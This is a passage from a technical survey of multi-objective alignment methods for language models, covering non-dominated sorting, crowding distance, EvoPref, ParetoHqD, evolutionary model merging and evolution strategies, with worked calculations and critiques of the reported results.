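Applying a strictly increasing function to any of the rewards does not change the layers, because dominance depends only on the order of the candidates' scores under each reward. This is convenient for reward models, whose scales are largely arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry model also allows a reward to shift by an unknown amount from one prompt to the next, but this does not affect the layers if all the candidates are responses to the same prompt.

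Crowding distance is less robust. It divides by the range, so multiplying a reward by 10 doesn't change it, but a nonlinear rescaling does. If we replace each score s on the second reward with 2^s, the scores of A, B, G and C become 4, 64, 128 and 256. B's crowding distance falls to 0.99 and G's rises to 1.43, so B is now discarded first. The order also reverses under hypervolume. On the original scale, B alone covers an area of 4 and G alone covers 3, so removing G loses less area. After the rescaling, these areas are 60 and 192. A developer can cause such a change unintentionally, for example by using a logistic function to map scores to between 0 and 1.

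For whole policies, the invariance holds only if the scores are averaged before they are rescaled. Suppose policy P scores 0 on one prompt and 10 on another, while policy Q scores 4 on both. P has the higher average, 5 against 4. If the square root of each score is taken before averaging, Q has the higher average, 2 against about 1.6, and the layers may change as a result.

The drawback of the invariance is that the sort ignores how much scores differ. A candidate with scores of (9.1, 0) would join layer 1, even though it scores 2 points lower than A on one reward and only 0.1 points higher on the other. A weighted sum would usually rank such a candidate near the bottom.

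### How selectivity fades

Adding rewards makes dominance rarer, because a candidate must score at least as well as another on every reward to dominate it. To see how quickly this happens, suppose N candidates have random scores, independent across candidates and across rewards, with no ties.

With two rewards, put the candidates in order of the first, best first. The k-th candidate is in layer 1 exactly when its second reward is the highest among the first k. Each of those k is equally likely to have the highest, so the probability is 1/k. The expected size of layer 1 is therefore the harmonic number

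$$H_N = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N},$$

which is about 3.4 for N = 16.

With three rewards, put them in order of the third. The k-th candidate is in layer 1 exactly when none of the candidates before it dominates it on the other two rewards. Among the first k, an average of H_k are non-dominated on those two, and the k-th is as likely as any other to be one of them, so the probability is H_k/k. Adding these up for N = 16 gives about 6.5. The same step works for any number of rewards. If L_M(N) is the expected size of layer 1 with M rewards, then

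$$L_M(N) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{L_{M-1}(k)}{k}, \qquad L_1(k) = 1.$$

*Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) states the correspondence behind this step, and *Rank-based Non-dominated Sorting* (2022) describes the resulting sums as generalized harmonic numbers. They give the following expected sizes:

| Rewards | 16 candidates | 64 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
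|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 (21%) | 4.7 (7%) | 7.5 (0.7%) |
| 3 | 6.5 (41%) | 12.1 (19%) | 28.8 (3%) |
| 4 | 9.5 (59%) | 22.1 (34%) | 76.5 (8%) |
| 5 | 11.9 (74%) | 32.8 (51%) | 157 (16%) |

Layer 1 is fairly selective with two rewards and 16 candidates, but with five rewards it includes three quarters of the candidates, even though the scores in this model are pure noise. Adding candidates helps, but each one requires generating another response or, if the candidates are policies, training another model.

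For large N, Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give the general growth formula as

$$L_M(N) \sim \frac{(\ln N)^{M-1}}{(M-1)!}.$$

The formula is stated for scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, but it also applies to any independent rewards with continuous distributions, because rescaling doesn't change the layers. It is inaccurate for small groups. For 16 candidates and five rewards, it gives 2.5, but the true figure is 11.9.

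Ilienko and Jin also find that dominance practically disappears at about M = 2 log₂ N rewards. One random candidate dominates another with probability 1/2^M, and there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the expected number of dominations is N(N − 1)/2^M. For 16 candidates and eight rewards, this is 0.94. On average, at most one of the 16 candidates falls outside layer 1, so the sorting barely distinguishes them. With 1,000 candidates, this happens at about 20 rewards.

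Real rewards are rarely independent. If some responses are better on every reward, the rewards correlate positively and layer 1 shrinks. Negative correlation, which is the reason people turn to these methods, makes layer 1 larger. Suppose two rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their sum can't exceed 1, with every allowed pair equally likely. Their correlation is −0.5, and the expected size of layer 1 is 6.1 of 16 candidates, almost as many as for three independent rewards. The size also grows roughly with the square root of N instead of its logarithm. With 1,000 candidates, layer 1 holds about 55, against 7.5 for two independent rewards. At a correlation of −1, all candidates are in layer 1.

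*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves a population of adapters with NSGA-II and reports a correlation of −0.67 between helpfulness and harmlessness, measured only among the adapters the method kept. Discarding dominated candidates produces a negative correlation by itself, so the correlation among candidates before selection is probably closer to zero.

### Why dominance alone can get stuck

Once most candidates share a layer, the tie-breaker determines most of the selection. Dang, Opris and Sudholt proved in *Why Dominance Is Not Enough* (2025) that keeping every non-dominated candidate and deleting the rest, without a tie-breaker, can fail badly. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of the result, algorithms that use dominance alone need exponential time on OneZeroMax-BinVal-TwoOpt, a benchmark function with two objectives, while three algorithms that add a second criterion need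 only quadratic time. NSGA-II adds crowding distance, NSGA-III adds reference rays (fixed directions in reward space, near each of which it tries to keep a candidate), and SMS-EMOA adds hypervolume.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (Dang, Opris and Sudholt, 2024), has a simpler function that shows how such a failure can happen. The function scores strings of n bits on two objectives. The first is the number of ones, except that the all-zeros string scores n + 1. The second is the number of zeros, except that the all-ones string scores n + 1. These two strings dominate all others, and no other string dominates anything.

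GSEMO is a simple algorithm that keeps only non-dominated strings. It starts with a random string and makes new ones by copying a string it has kept and flipping each bit with probability 1/n. If it finds one of the special strings, say the one with all zeros, it deletes the rest of the population, because that string dominates everything else. To find the other special string, it then has to flip all n bits in a single step, which takes nⁿ attempts on average, or about 10²⁶ for n = 20.

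NSGA-II puts the string of all zeros in layer 1 and the other strings in layer 2, then fills the remaining places from layer 2. The string with the most ones is at the end of that layer, so it has an infinite crowding distance and survives. Its descendants can gain ones a few at a time until they reach the other special string, which takes on the order of n log n evaluations for a fixed population size. The proof requires a population of at least four. It also requires removing duplicate strings, because copies of one string could otherwise fill the places.

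So the places given to spread-out candidates keep dominated candidates that may lead to better ones, including those at the extremes. A different measure of spread may not do this. On the same function, *SPEA2+* proves that SPEA2, which measures spread by the distance to a candidate's k-th nearest neighbor, needs exponential time for any constant population size. The paper's modified version needs only polynomial time.

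These results come from worst-case problems that researchers designed to show differences between algorithms, and fine-tuning a language model is very different from flipping bits. The results are most relevant to methods that create new models from old ones, where deleting a dominated model also rules out every model that could have been derived from it. A method that samples fresh responses from one policy keeps no such population, but it can still lose variety if it trains on too narrow a selection.

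### Crowding distance with three or more rewards

With two rewards, putting a layer in order of one reward gives the reverse of its order on the other. A candidate therefore has the same two neighbors on both, and they really are near it. With three rewards this is no longer true. Consider a balanced candidate at (5, 5, 5) and six specialists:

- (4.9, 9, 1) and (5.1, 1, 9)
- (9, 4.9, 1) and (1, 5.1, 9)
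- (9, 1, 4.9) and (1, 9, 5.1)

No candidate dominates another. On each reward, the balanced candidate has one neighbor 0.1 below it and one 0.1 above, so its crowding distance is 3 × 0.2/8 = 0.075. Every specialist's crowding distance is at least 0.5. NSGA-II would therefore treat the balanced candidate as the most crowded and drop it first, although the nearest specialist is more than 5 points away.

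*Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) identifies this as the cause of the algorithm's trouble with many objectives. It proves that on a benchmark where every solution is Pareto optimal, NSGA-II's population misses a constant fraction of the front for at least exponential time. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) extends the finding to another benchmark, with four or more objectives. With four objectives and 100-bit strings, the front has 2,601 points, but at most 408 candidates can have a crowding distance above zero. NSGA-II picks survivors from the rest at random, so it loses points on the front. The exact zeros come from ties between whole-number scores, so they would be rare with the continuous scores of most reward models, but the problem in the example above would remain.

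As rewards are added, non-dominated sorting therefore separates fewer candidates, so more decisions depend on the crowding distance, which also becomes less reliable.

### Two alternatives

SMS-EMOA keeps the layers but replaces the crowding distance with hypervolume. It produces one new candidate at a time, then removes the candidate from the last layer whose loss would reduce the hypervolume least. In the example with seven candidates, if we keep the ends A and C, it removes G again, because losing G reduces the area by 3 and losing B reduces it by 4. Hypervolume takes all rewards into account jointly, so a balanced candidate far from the others keeps its value. *Runtime Analysis of the SMS-EMOA for Many-Objective Optimization* (2023) analyses the algorithm on a family of problems that includes the benchmark on which NSGA-II needs exponential time. But the analysis assumes a population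 at least as large as the largest set of solutions in which none dominates another. With eight objectives and 100 bits, that set can have up to about 457,000 members, which is too many language models to keep. Computing hypervolume exactly also becomes slow as the number of rewards grows.

MOEA/D uses sets of preference weights, spread over the possible trade-offs, instead of layers. Each set defines a separate problem with a single score, and MOEA/D solves these problems in parallel. Guo and colleagues compare their own method with MOEA/D, which they run with 32 sets of weights and the Tchebycheff score (the largest weighted shortfall from the best value on each objective). In our example, the best values are 9 and 8. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), A has the smallest score, 1.2. B has the smallest score with (0.5, 0.5), at 1, and G has the smallest with (0.2, 0.8), at 0.8.

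MOEA/D gives each candidate a single score for a given set of preference weights. Two candidates almost always have different scores, however many rewards there are, so MOEA/D doesn't lose selectivity as non-dominated layers do. However, unlike non-dominated sorting, it depends on the scales of the rewards, and it needs more sets of weights to cover the trade-offs as rewards are added. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 sets for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

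## Can a population of models be evolved towards the front?

A genetic algorithm such as NSGA-II can in principle evolve a set of language models that spreads along the Pareto front of policies. The search is computationally demanding because each candidate is a model, and scoring it means generating hundreds of responses. Adapters make the search practical, since the whole population can share one frozen base model.

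Guo and colleagues' EvoPref algorithm evolves adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to optimize scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty at once.

### How EvoPref works

The population consists of 32 adapters of rank 16, which start as small random numbers. Each generation has five steps:

1. The algorithm draws 256 prompts, and every adapter responds to all of them. A reward model scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. Harmlessness is the share of responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labels as safe. Honesty is the accuracy on 100 fixed questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.
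2. Each adapter competes for a place in an archive, a 10 × 10 × 10 grid over the three scores. A cell holds one adapter, and a newcomer gets in if the cell is empty or if it dominates the occupant.
3. NSGA-II selects parents from the population.
4. Mutation adds random noise to every parameter of a parent, with a standard deviation σ that starts at 0.01. Every ten generations, σ grows by a fifth if more than 20% of the offspring beat their parents, and shrinks by about 5% if fewer do.
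5. With a probability of 0.3, the algorithm also crosses an offspring with an adapter from the archive.

After 50 generations, EvoPref returns the archive, which holds 187 adapters on average. Not all of these are on the Pareto front, even when compared only with each other, because an adapter keeps its cell even if an adapter in a different cell dominates it.

The crossover works on the two factors of an adapter, B and A, whose product is the correction to the base model:

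$$A' = \gamma A_1 + (1-\gamma) A_2, \qquad B' = \gamma B_1 + (1-\gamma) B_2,$$

with γ drawn between 0.3 and 0.7. Averaging the two corrections themselves could double the rank to 32, whereas this keeps it at 16. But the child is not an average of its parents. For γ = ½ its correction is

$$B'A' = \tfrac14\,(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1),$$

and the last two terms come from neither parent. The result also depends on how each parent happens to be written down. Flipping the signs of both B and A leaves an adapter's behavior unchanged, but crossing an adapter with its flipped twin at γ = ½ gives zero, which is the unmodified base model. Adapters that descend from a recent common ancestor have similar factors, so this is mainly a risk for distant relatives. The operator does seem to help, since coverage (defined below) falls from 82.5% to 79.0% without it.

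One run needs 32 × 50 × 256 = 409,600 responses of up to 512 tokens each, plus 160,000 answers to the honesty questions. It computes no gradients, so peak memory is only 24 gigabytes, compared with 40 for DPO.

### What Guo and colleagues found

Each method ran 30 times and had the same budget of 48 GPU-hours. Four baselines, DPO and its variants IPO, KTO and ORPO, train by gradient on preference pairs. Three others, MOEA/D, SMS-EMOA and CMA-ES, are evolutionary. CMA-ES optimizes a single weighted sum and adapts the shape of its mutations as it runs. Random search samples adapters without selection between generations.

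Coverage, in this paper, is the percentage of 50 clusters of prompts on which accuracy exceeds 60%. The collapse rate is the percentage of prompts with a template similarity above 90%, so it counts formulaic responses. RewardBench tests how often a model favors the better of two responses. These are the medians:

| Method | Coverage (%) | Collapse rate (%) | Hypervolume | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
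| DPO | 67.1 | 23.3 | – | 74.9 |
| ORPO | 70.0 | 20.6 | – | 75.0 |
| Random search | 68.8 | – | 0.75 | 71.3 |
| CMA-ES | 72.5 | 18.1 | 0.71 | 74.0 |
| MOEA/D | 76.9 | 15.5 | 0.80 | 74.5 |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2 | 14.1 | 0.82 | 74.8 |
| EvoPref | 82.5 | 11.0 | 0.84 | 75.5 |
| EvoPref without archive | 71.2 | – | 0.79 | 73.1 |
| EvoPref without crowding distance | 70.0 | – | 0.81 | 74.0 |

EvoPref has the best value in every column. It leads ORPO by only half a point on RewardBench, and the middle halves of the two methods' runs overlap almost completely (74.6 to 76.3 for EvoPref, 74.1 to 76.0 for ORPO). Its lead in coverage is much larger and persists on real user queries from outside the training data, where coverage is 79.8% for EvoPref and 67.1% for ORPO.

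Coverage in this sense has little to do with coverage of the Pareto front. A single good model could pass the 60% mark on all 50 clusters and score 100%, although it is only one point on the front. Hypervolume is closer to what matters here, and it ranks the methods differently. Removing the crowding distance lowers coverage by 12.5 points but hypervolume only slightly, and the version without it still has a larger hypervolume than MOEA/D, whose coverage is 7 points higher.

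The ablations fit the theory of Dang, Opris and Sudholt that dominance needs a second criterion to work well. Without either the archive or the crowding distance, EvoPref is within 2.4 points of random search on coverage. The ablations also suggest that NSGA-II isn't the best part of the design. SMS-EMOA, which has no archive as described in the paper, reaches 78.2%, while EvoPref without its archive reaches 71.2%. SMS-EMOA with the archive added might well beat both, but nobody seems to have tried it.

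### Selection on noisy scores

An adapter's measured harmlessness is an estimate. If the true rate of safe responses is 90%, then on 256 prompts the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 256} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 percentage points. This is large compared with the differences that selection has to detect. Suppose adapter P is safe 91% of the time and adapter Q 90%, and each answers its own 256 prompts. The difference between their measured rates has a standard error of 2.6 points, so Q comes out ahead about 35% of the time (counting ties as half).

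Non-dominated sorting makes this worse, because P must score higher than Q on every reward to dominate it. If P is truly better on all three rewards, and each comparison independently has a 65% chance of being right, P dominates Q in the measured scores only 0.65³ ≈ 27% of the time. Usually neither dominates, and the sort puts the worse adapter in the same layer as the better one. Noise therefore enlarges layer 1, much as extra rewards do, and makes selection depend more on crowding distance. In a population of 32 adapters that are all safe 90% of the time, independent errors would spread the measured rates from about 86% to 94%, and the luckiest adapter would get an infinite crowding distance.

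Giving all adapters the same prompts, as EvoPref does, makes comparisons much less noisy, because a batch with many dangerous requests lowers every adapter's score. If P and Q get different verdicts on only 5% of prompts, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.4 points, Q comes out ahead 24% of the time, and the sort detects the dominance 44% of the time. Some noise remains because the adapters sample their responses at random.

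The archive doesn't share this benefit, because its members keep the scores from the batch on which they entered, and later adapters have to dominate those scores on different prompts. An adapter that was scored on an easy batch can therefore keep its cell for the rest of the run. An adapter scored twice could also fall into two neighbouring cells and count as two different trade-offs.

The 100 honesty questions, by contrast, never change, so comparisons between adapters are consistent. But as an estimate of honesty in general, an accuracy near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. Fifty generations of selection can favor adapters that happen to do well on those particular questions.

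### Does evolution beat gradients?

Guo and colleagues conclude from the coverage figures that population-based exploration is fundamentally better than gradient training at avoiding collapse. Their experiment can't support this, mainly because the gradient baselines had a different task. DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO each learned one objective from human preference pairs and produced one model, whereas EvoPref optimized three scores directly and produced over a hundred models. The experiment includes no gradient method that resolves conflicts between the three rewards, not even a set of GRPO runs with different preference weights. The paper discusses "rewarded soups", which averages the parameters of models trained on separate rewards, but does not test it.

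The random search result casts doubt on the claim. Random search reaches 68.8% coverage, more than DPO's 67.1% and slightly less than ORPO's 70.0%, so a method that learns nothing from one generation to the next does about as well as gradient training on this measure. Either gradient training adds almost nothing to coverage, or Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is already a chat model, starts near that level. The unmodified model's coverage would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report it.

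The evaluation also overlaps with the training signal. Llama Guard 3 scores harmlessness during evolution and safety afterwards. The 100 questions used to score honesty during evolution are also among the 817 in the final TruthfulQA test, where EvoPref scores 53.3% and ORPO 51.5%. That gap is about 15 questions, so the overlap could explain all of it.

Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile with each other:

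- With 50 clusters, a model's coverage is a multiple of 2%, and the median of 30 such values is a whole number. DPO's median is 67.1%. Each run's figure must be an average of something, but the paper does not say what, or whether EvoPref's coverage belongs to one adapter or to the archive as a whole.
- The paper derives a lower bound on expected coverage, 1 − exp(−μT/(g³c)), for a population of μ = 32, T = 50 generations, a grid with g = 10 and about c = 4 cells per type of preference. It gives the prediction as 80%, close to the observed value. The formula actually gives 33%.
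- About 34% of the archive, or 64 adapters, supposedly has helpfulness above 0.82 and harmlessness between 0.75 and 0.85. That region of the grid has only 40 cells, and each holds one adapter.

The main results need an independent replication before anyone relies on them, though none of this proves them wrong. The comparison with the other evolutionary methods is the most informative, since those methods had the same type of adapter and the same budget.

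Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their theory relies on simplifying assumptions, such as equally large basins around each solution, and that it motivates the method without providing guarantees. They did no human evaluation and relied on imperfect reward models. Their only experiments above 7 billion parameters are preliminary ones at 13 billion, and they expect that models of 70 billion would need ways to estimate scores with less compute. They concede that a well-tuned gradient method may find a single good model faster.

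The first author's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), addresses one of the objections. It describes a rather different version of EvoPref, which runs for 200 generations on Llama-3-8B with two objectives, a reward and the distance between an adapter's behavior and its nearest neighbor's. The thesis measures coverage as the share of a 75-cell grid of behaviors that the models fill. One DPO model covers 34.7%, 28 DPO models with different random seeds cover 54.3%, and EvoPref's 28 adapters cover 81.7%. So about 20 of the 47 points between a single DPO model and EvoPref come from having more models.

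The remaining 27 points probably overstate the advantage of evolution. EvoPref was optimizing for behavioral distance, while all 28 DPO runs shared one objective that did not reward diversity. DPO runs with different preference weights would have been a harder test. EvoPref's diversity also comes with a lower mean reward in this version, 0.83 compared with 0.88 for DPO, although its best adapter reaches 0.87.

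### Evolving combinations of trained models

Evolution is easier if most of the training is done with gradients first. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab et al., 2026) trains one adapter per reward with PPO, freezes these experts, and evolves only a small gating network that sets how much of each expert to use at each layer of the model. The network takes the model's internal state as input, so the mixture can differ between a harmless question and a dangerous one. It has about a million parameters, compared with roughly 7 million in each of EvoPref's adapters.

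In each generation, the algorithm discards the dominated networks and then fills the next population one at a time, always adding the network that increases the hypervolume most. On a task with one reward for helpfulness and one for safety, using LLaMA-2-7B, Kong and colleagues report a hypervolume of 0.807. Replacing this selection rule with NSGA-II's crowding distance lowers it to 0.786. A gating network trained by gradient on a weighted sum gives 0.603, but they took this figure from another method. The gap is also much smaller on Qwen2-7B, at 0.888 against 0.846.

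Their own results suggest that the gap comes from poor MORLHF training, though they attribute it to concave parts of the front that a weighted sum can't reach. MORLHF, which trains a separate model for each set of preference weights, averages 0.71 on this task when they score every model by its own weighted sum, and the evolved networks average 0.78. But with all the weight on safety, MORLHF has the same objective as the safety expert, and it scores 0.65 where the expert scores 0.96. That shortfall comes from a failed training run, not from the shape of the front. The evolved networks can only recombine what the frozen experts already do, and they lose to MORLHF by 0.73 to 0.75 on a three-reward assistant task, where MORLHF trained better.

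Kong and colleagues take more care over noise than EvoPref does. Every generation scores parents and offspring together on 1,024 fresh prompts, which halves the standard error and means that nobody keeps an old lucky score. They prove that a network that falls short by a margin δ survives T generations through luck with a probability of at most ρ^T, where

$$\rho = 2\exp(-2 \cdot 1024 \cdot \delta^2)$$

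for rewards between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.05, ρ is about 0.01. Below δ ≈ 0.018, however, ρ is greater than 1 and the bound says nothing, so small differences remain hard to detect even with four times as many prompts. They also tried giving a bonus to networks that had scored well over many generations. This made the front worse, because established networks crowded out promising new ones.

Model merging goes further and avoids new training. It combines the parameters of existing fine-tuned models according to a recipe, such as how much of each model to use in each layer, and an evolutionary algorithm searches over recipes. *MERGE³* (2025) treats performance on each task as a separate objective and uses NSGA-II to look for the Pareto front of merged models. *Model Merging* (2026) uses the same formulation. Each recipe consists of only a few numbers, but every candidate must still be evaluated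 on test questions, which *EvoGM* (2026) identifies as the usual bottleneck. *MERGE³* reduces this evaluation by testing on a small subset of questions and estimating the full score from the answers, which makes the method feasible on consumer GPUs.

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends such methods for balancing safety with reasoning ability, because a developer can choose a trade-off after the search. It also warns that the methods depend heavily on the quality of the scores and that the number of possible recipes grows quickly with a model's depth.

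Bayesian optimization may be a better way than evolution to search for recipes when each evaluation takes a lot of compute. It fits a statistical model to the candidates tested so far and uses it to choose the next one. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) applies this to merges of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and gets a higher average hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 settings. A comparison with NSGA-II using the same amount of compute would be more useful.

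### Does gradient-free search scale to larger models?

There is reason to doubt that it does, because nearly all of the change a mutation makes is unrelated to any particular reward, and this should get worse with more parameters. An EvoPref adapter has about 6.8 million parameters, and a mutation with σ = 0.01 moves it a distance of about 26 in parameter space. But the mutation typically moves it only 0.01 along the gradient of a given reward, and even the best of 32 mutations moves it about 0.02.

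In practice, large pretrained models are easier to search than this suggests. Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that random changes to a model's parameters improve its performance on a task more often as models get larger. They tried 5,000 random changes to a 7-billion-parameter model, kept the best of the resulting models and combined their answers by voting. This was competitive with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The frequency of helpful changes in large models may explain why random search does so well in the EvoPref experiments.

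How often this works depends on the behavior. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) ran the same kind of search on 18 models and found versions of 12 of them that were better at grade-school mathematics. It found no improved version of any model for the three behaviors that only a narrow range of parameter changes could bring out. The search may fail in the same way for a developer who wants an unusual trade-off between rewards.

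Evolution strategies make better use of random changes than selecting the best does. They add noise ε₁, …, ε_n to a single model's parameters, score each altered copy with F, and move the model by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{k=1}^{n} F(\theta + \sigma \varepsilon_k)\, \varepsilon_k,$$

where α is the step size. Bad copies contribute information as well as good ones, and the sum estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of F. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to all the parameters of models with billions of them, and reported better results than established reinforcement learning methods.

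Later work is less favorable to evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) repeated the comparison with GRPO and found that evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 percentage points of it but did not beat it. The paper suggests that different GRPO implementations or settings may explain the disagreement with earlier results. The models trained with evolution strategies also lost more of their earlier abilities. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) summarises the explanation as larger updates that change more of the parameters. Forgetting matters for alignment because a model that loses its safety training while learning to be helpful moves along the front, or away from it, without anyone having chosen that.

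The computing problem looks easier to solve. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds each random change from thin matrices, much as LoRA does, so that each response in a batch can come from a different altered model. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that, under a locally linear approximation, using thin matrices adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance in a layer 4,096 wide. They tested an improved version of EGGROLL in fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. For the same running time, it beat the original in eleven settings and was not significantly worse in any.

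An evolution strategy of this kind trains one model on one score, so by itself it yields a single point on the front. But several reward models could score the responses from the same altered copies, which would give a separate gradient estimate for each reward without generating more responses.

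## How does rejection sampling from the front work?

Sorting responses takes much less computation than evolving a population of models, which requires scoring every model again in each generation. A developer collects a pool of responses, scores each one with every reward model, sorts the reward vectors into layers, and fine-tunes a model only on responses from the best layers. All the scoring happens before training, so there is no reinforcement learning loop. The selected responses can serve as examples to imitate, or as the preferred responses in pairs for DPO and related methods.

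### Choosing examples for each trade-off

Gu and colleagues call their method ParetoHqD, for "Pareto high-quality data". It starts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 prompts with responses. One reward model scores each response for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. The first layer is too small to train on. If the two scores were independent, it would contain about 13 responses on average. The method therefore adds the second layer, the third and so on until it has at least 550 responses. Eleven models with 100 separate examples each would need 1,100, but half as many are enough because models with similar preference weights can share examples.

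To pick the 100 examples for preference weights ω, the method draws a ray through reward space. Let r^max and r^min be the highest and lowest scores that each reward model gives anywhere in the dataset. The ray is

$$\mathcal{P} = \{\, r^{\max} + \lambda\,(W - r^{\max}) : \lambda \ge 0 \,\}, \qquad W = r^{\min} + \omega \odot (r^{\max} - r^{\min}),$$

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The ray starts at an ideal point with the best score on every reward, which normally no response reaches, and passes through W. The 100 responses closest to the ray become the training set for ω.

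If both rewards run from 0 to 1, W is simply ω. For preference weights of (0.7, 0.3), the ray runs from (1, 1) through (0.7, 0.3), so a response on it falls short of the ideal by 0.3 on the first reward for every 0.7 on the second. With two rewards, every point on the ray satisfies

$$\omega_1 (1 - r_1) = \omega_2 (1 - r_2),$$

which means that the weighted shortfalls are equal. Tchebycheff scalarization aims for the same balance, and like it, the ray can reach dents in a front of responses that a weighted sum misses. (With three or more rewards the two no longer coincide in general.)

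The ray is useful only with the sorting, because it also passes through bad responses. On the extortion prompt, with equal preference weights, the response that repeats "What?" scores (0.1, 0.5) and lies closer to the ray than either the response that gives the address or the one-sentence refusal. Only the sorting keeps it out of the training set, by placing it in a lower layer.

Gu and colleagues then fine-tune adapters for Llama-2 7B for 200 steps, with eight examples per step. Each model is trained on its 100 examples 16 times, which can cause overfitting. A second stage is meant to reduce that overfitting. It uses three of the first-stage models, one for each reward and a balanced one (M + 1 models for M rewards), and each answers the same 10,000 prompts. The method sorts each model's responses separately, picks the 50 nearest to each ray, and continues the fine-tuning on those.

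The choice of which model's responses to use is rather crude, because it depends only on which reward has the largest preference weight. For example, the model for (0.6, 0.4) is trained on the (1, 0) specialist's responses. The balanced model's 10,000 responses are used for only one of the eleven models.

A more serious weakness is that the sorting compares responses to different prompts. In the second stage each model gives one response per prompt, so the method never compares two answers to the same prompt. A friendly answer about baking can score well on both rewards without resolving any conflict, and it may keep a skillful answer to the extortionist from being selected. It would help to know how many of the 100 selected prompts involve a conflict.

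### What explains the ParetoHqD results?

These are the results of Gu and colleagues on HH-RLHF with two rewards:

| Method | Models compared | Collapsed responses (%) | GPU-hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF (weighted-sum RLHF) | 5 | 35.39 | 2,272.84 | 0.3777 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 31.29 | 923.68 | 0.3605 |
| MOD | 11 | 49.71 | 923.68 | 0.3545 |
| MODPO | 5 | 13.99 | 514.19 | 0.5074 |
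| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 41.88 | 132.47 | 0.6325 |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 7.03 | 55.87 | 0.7526 |

Like Rewarded Soups, MOD starts from models trained on one reward each, but it combines their predictions for each next token instead of their parameters. MODPO is a version of DPO for several rewards. Rewards-in-Context, the strongest competitor, puts the reward scores of each training response into its prompt, so that the model learns what a response with given scores looks like. After training, the developer gets a particular trade-off by converting preference weights into target scores and putting those into the prompt. Gu and colleagues object that, with two rewards, this conversion always sets the target to the maximum for whichever reward has a weight above one half, which limits the trade-offs it can express.

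ParetoHqD has the largest hypervolume and uses the least compute, most of which goes to generating the second-stage responses. It also does best on summarizing Reddit posts and on a version of the assistant task with humor as a third reward.

A response counts as collapsed if it has fewer than five words or repeats a phrase of up to four words more than three times. Gu and colleagues blame the high collapse rates on the weighted sum, which they think teaches a model conflicting patterns. Their own ablation points to the amount of data instead:

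| Model | Collapsed responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, no fine-tuning | 18.63 |
| Fine-tuned on the whole dataset | 35.74 |
| Fine-tuned on the top 100 by weighted sum | 6.74 |
| Fine-tuned on 100 from ParetoHqD's first stage | 6.11 |

The second of these models is described as trained on the top responses by weighted sum, but the "top" here is the entire dataset, so the weighted sum excludes nothing and cannot have caused the 35.74% rate. MORLHF starts with fine-tuning on the training set and ends up at almost the same rate, which suggests that the problem came from that fine-tuning. Choosing 100 examples by weighted sum removes nearly all of the collapse, so the sorting and the rays account for little of that improvement.

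They do improve the spread of the resulting models. On the full dataset, whose front of responses has no dent, the examples with the highest weighted sums are scattered along the front. Changing the preference weights a little leaves most of these examples selected, so models for similar preferences train on much the same data and behave alike. The examples near a ray form a tighter cluster that moves as the preference weights change. Gu and colleagues also built a subset of the data with a dent in its front. On that subset, the weighted sum selected no examples from the dent, and the models trained on its selections left a gap in the front of policies.

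The second test confirms that the concave-front objection applies to data selection, but it uses a dataset designed to produce the failure. The first test is more relevant to developers because it uses the data without altering it. A developer who prefers weighted sums could probably get some of the same benefit by spacing out the selected examples.

The hypervolumes are harder to interpret because Gu and colleagues use the same reward models to select the training data and score the results. Both reward models are small, built on GPT-2 Large, and neither checks facts. In one printed response, the model trained for helpfulness alone writes that the Black Lives Matter movement began after the killing of George Floyd in 2020, although it began in 2013. Both ParetoHqD responses in the comparison with other methods end in lists of web addresses. The reward models may give such lists higher scores,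 but two examples aren't enough to tell.

### Learning from pairs

Sorting can supply both good and bad responses, so it can be used for training on pairs as well as for imitation, which uses only good ones. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses sorting to train on pairs for models that generate images from text. Its method, CaPO, generates 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts. Three reward models score every image: MPS for overall human preference, VQAscore for how well the image matches the text, and VILA for aesthetic quality.

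CaPO first turns each score into a win rate against the N − 1 other images for the same prompt:

$$R(x_i) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma\big(r(x_i) - r(x_j)\big).$$

For example, three images with scores of 0, 1 and 3 have win rates of 0.16, 0.43 and 0.92. Adding 5 to all three scores doesn't change the win rates, so the conversion removes the unknown shift between prompts that the Bradley–Terry model allows. It also limits the effect of extreme scores. Raising the 3 to 10 only lifts that image's win rate from 0.92 to 1.00.

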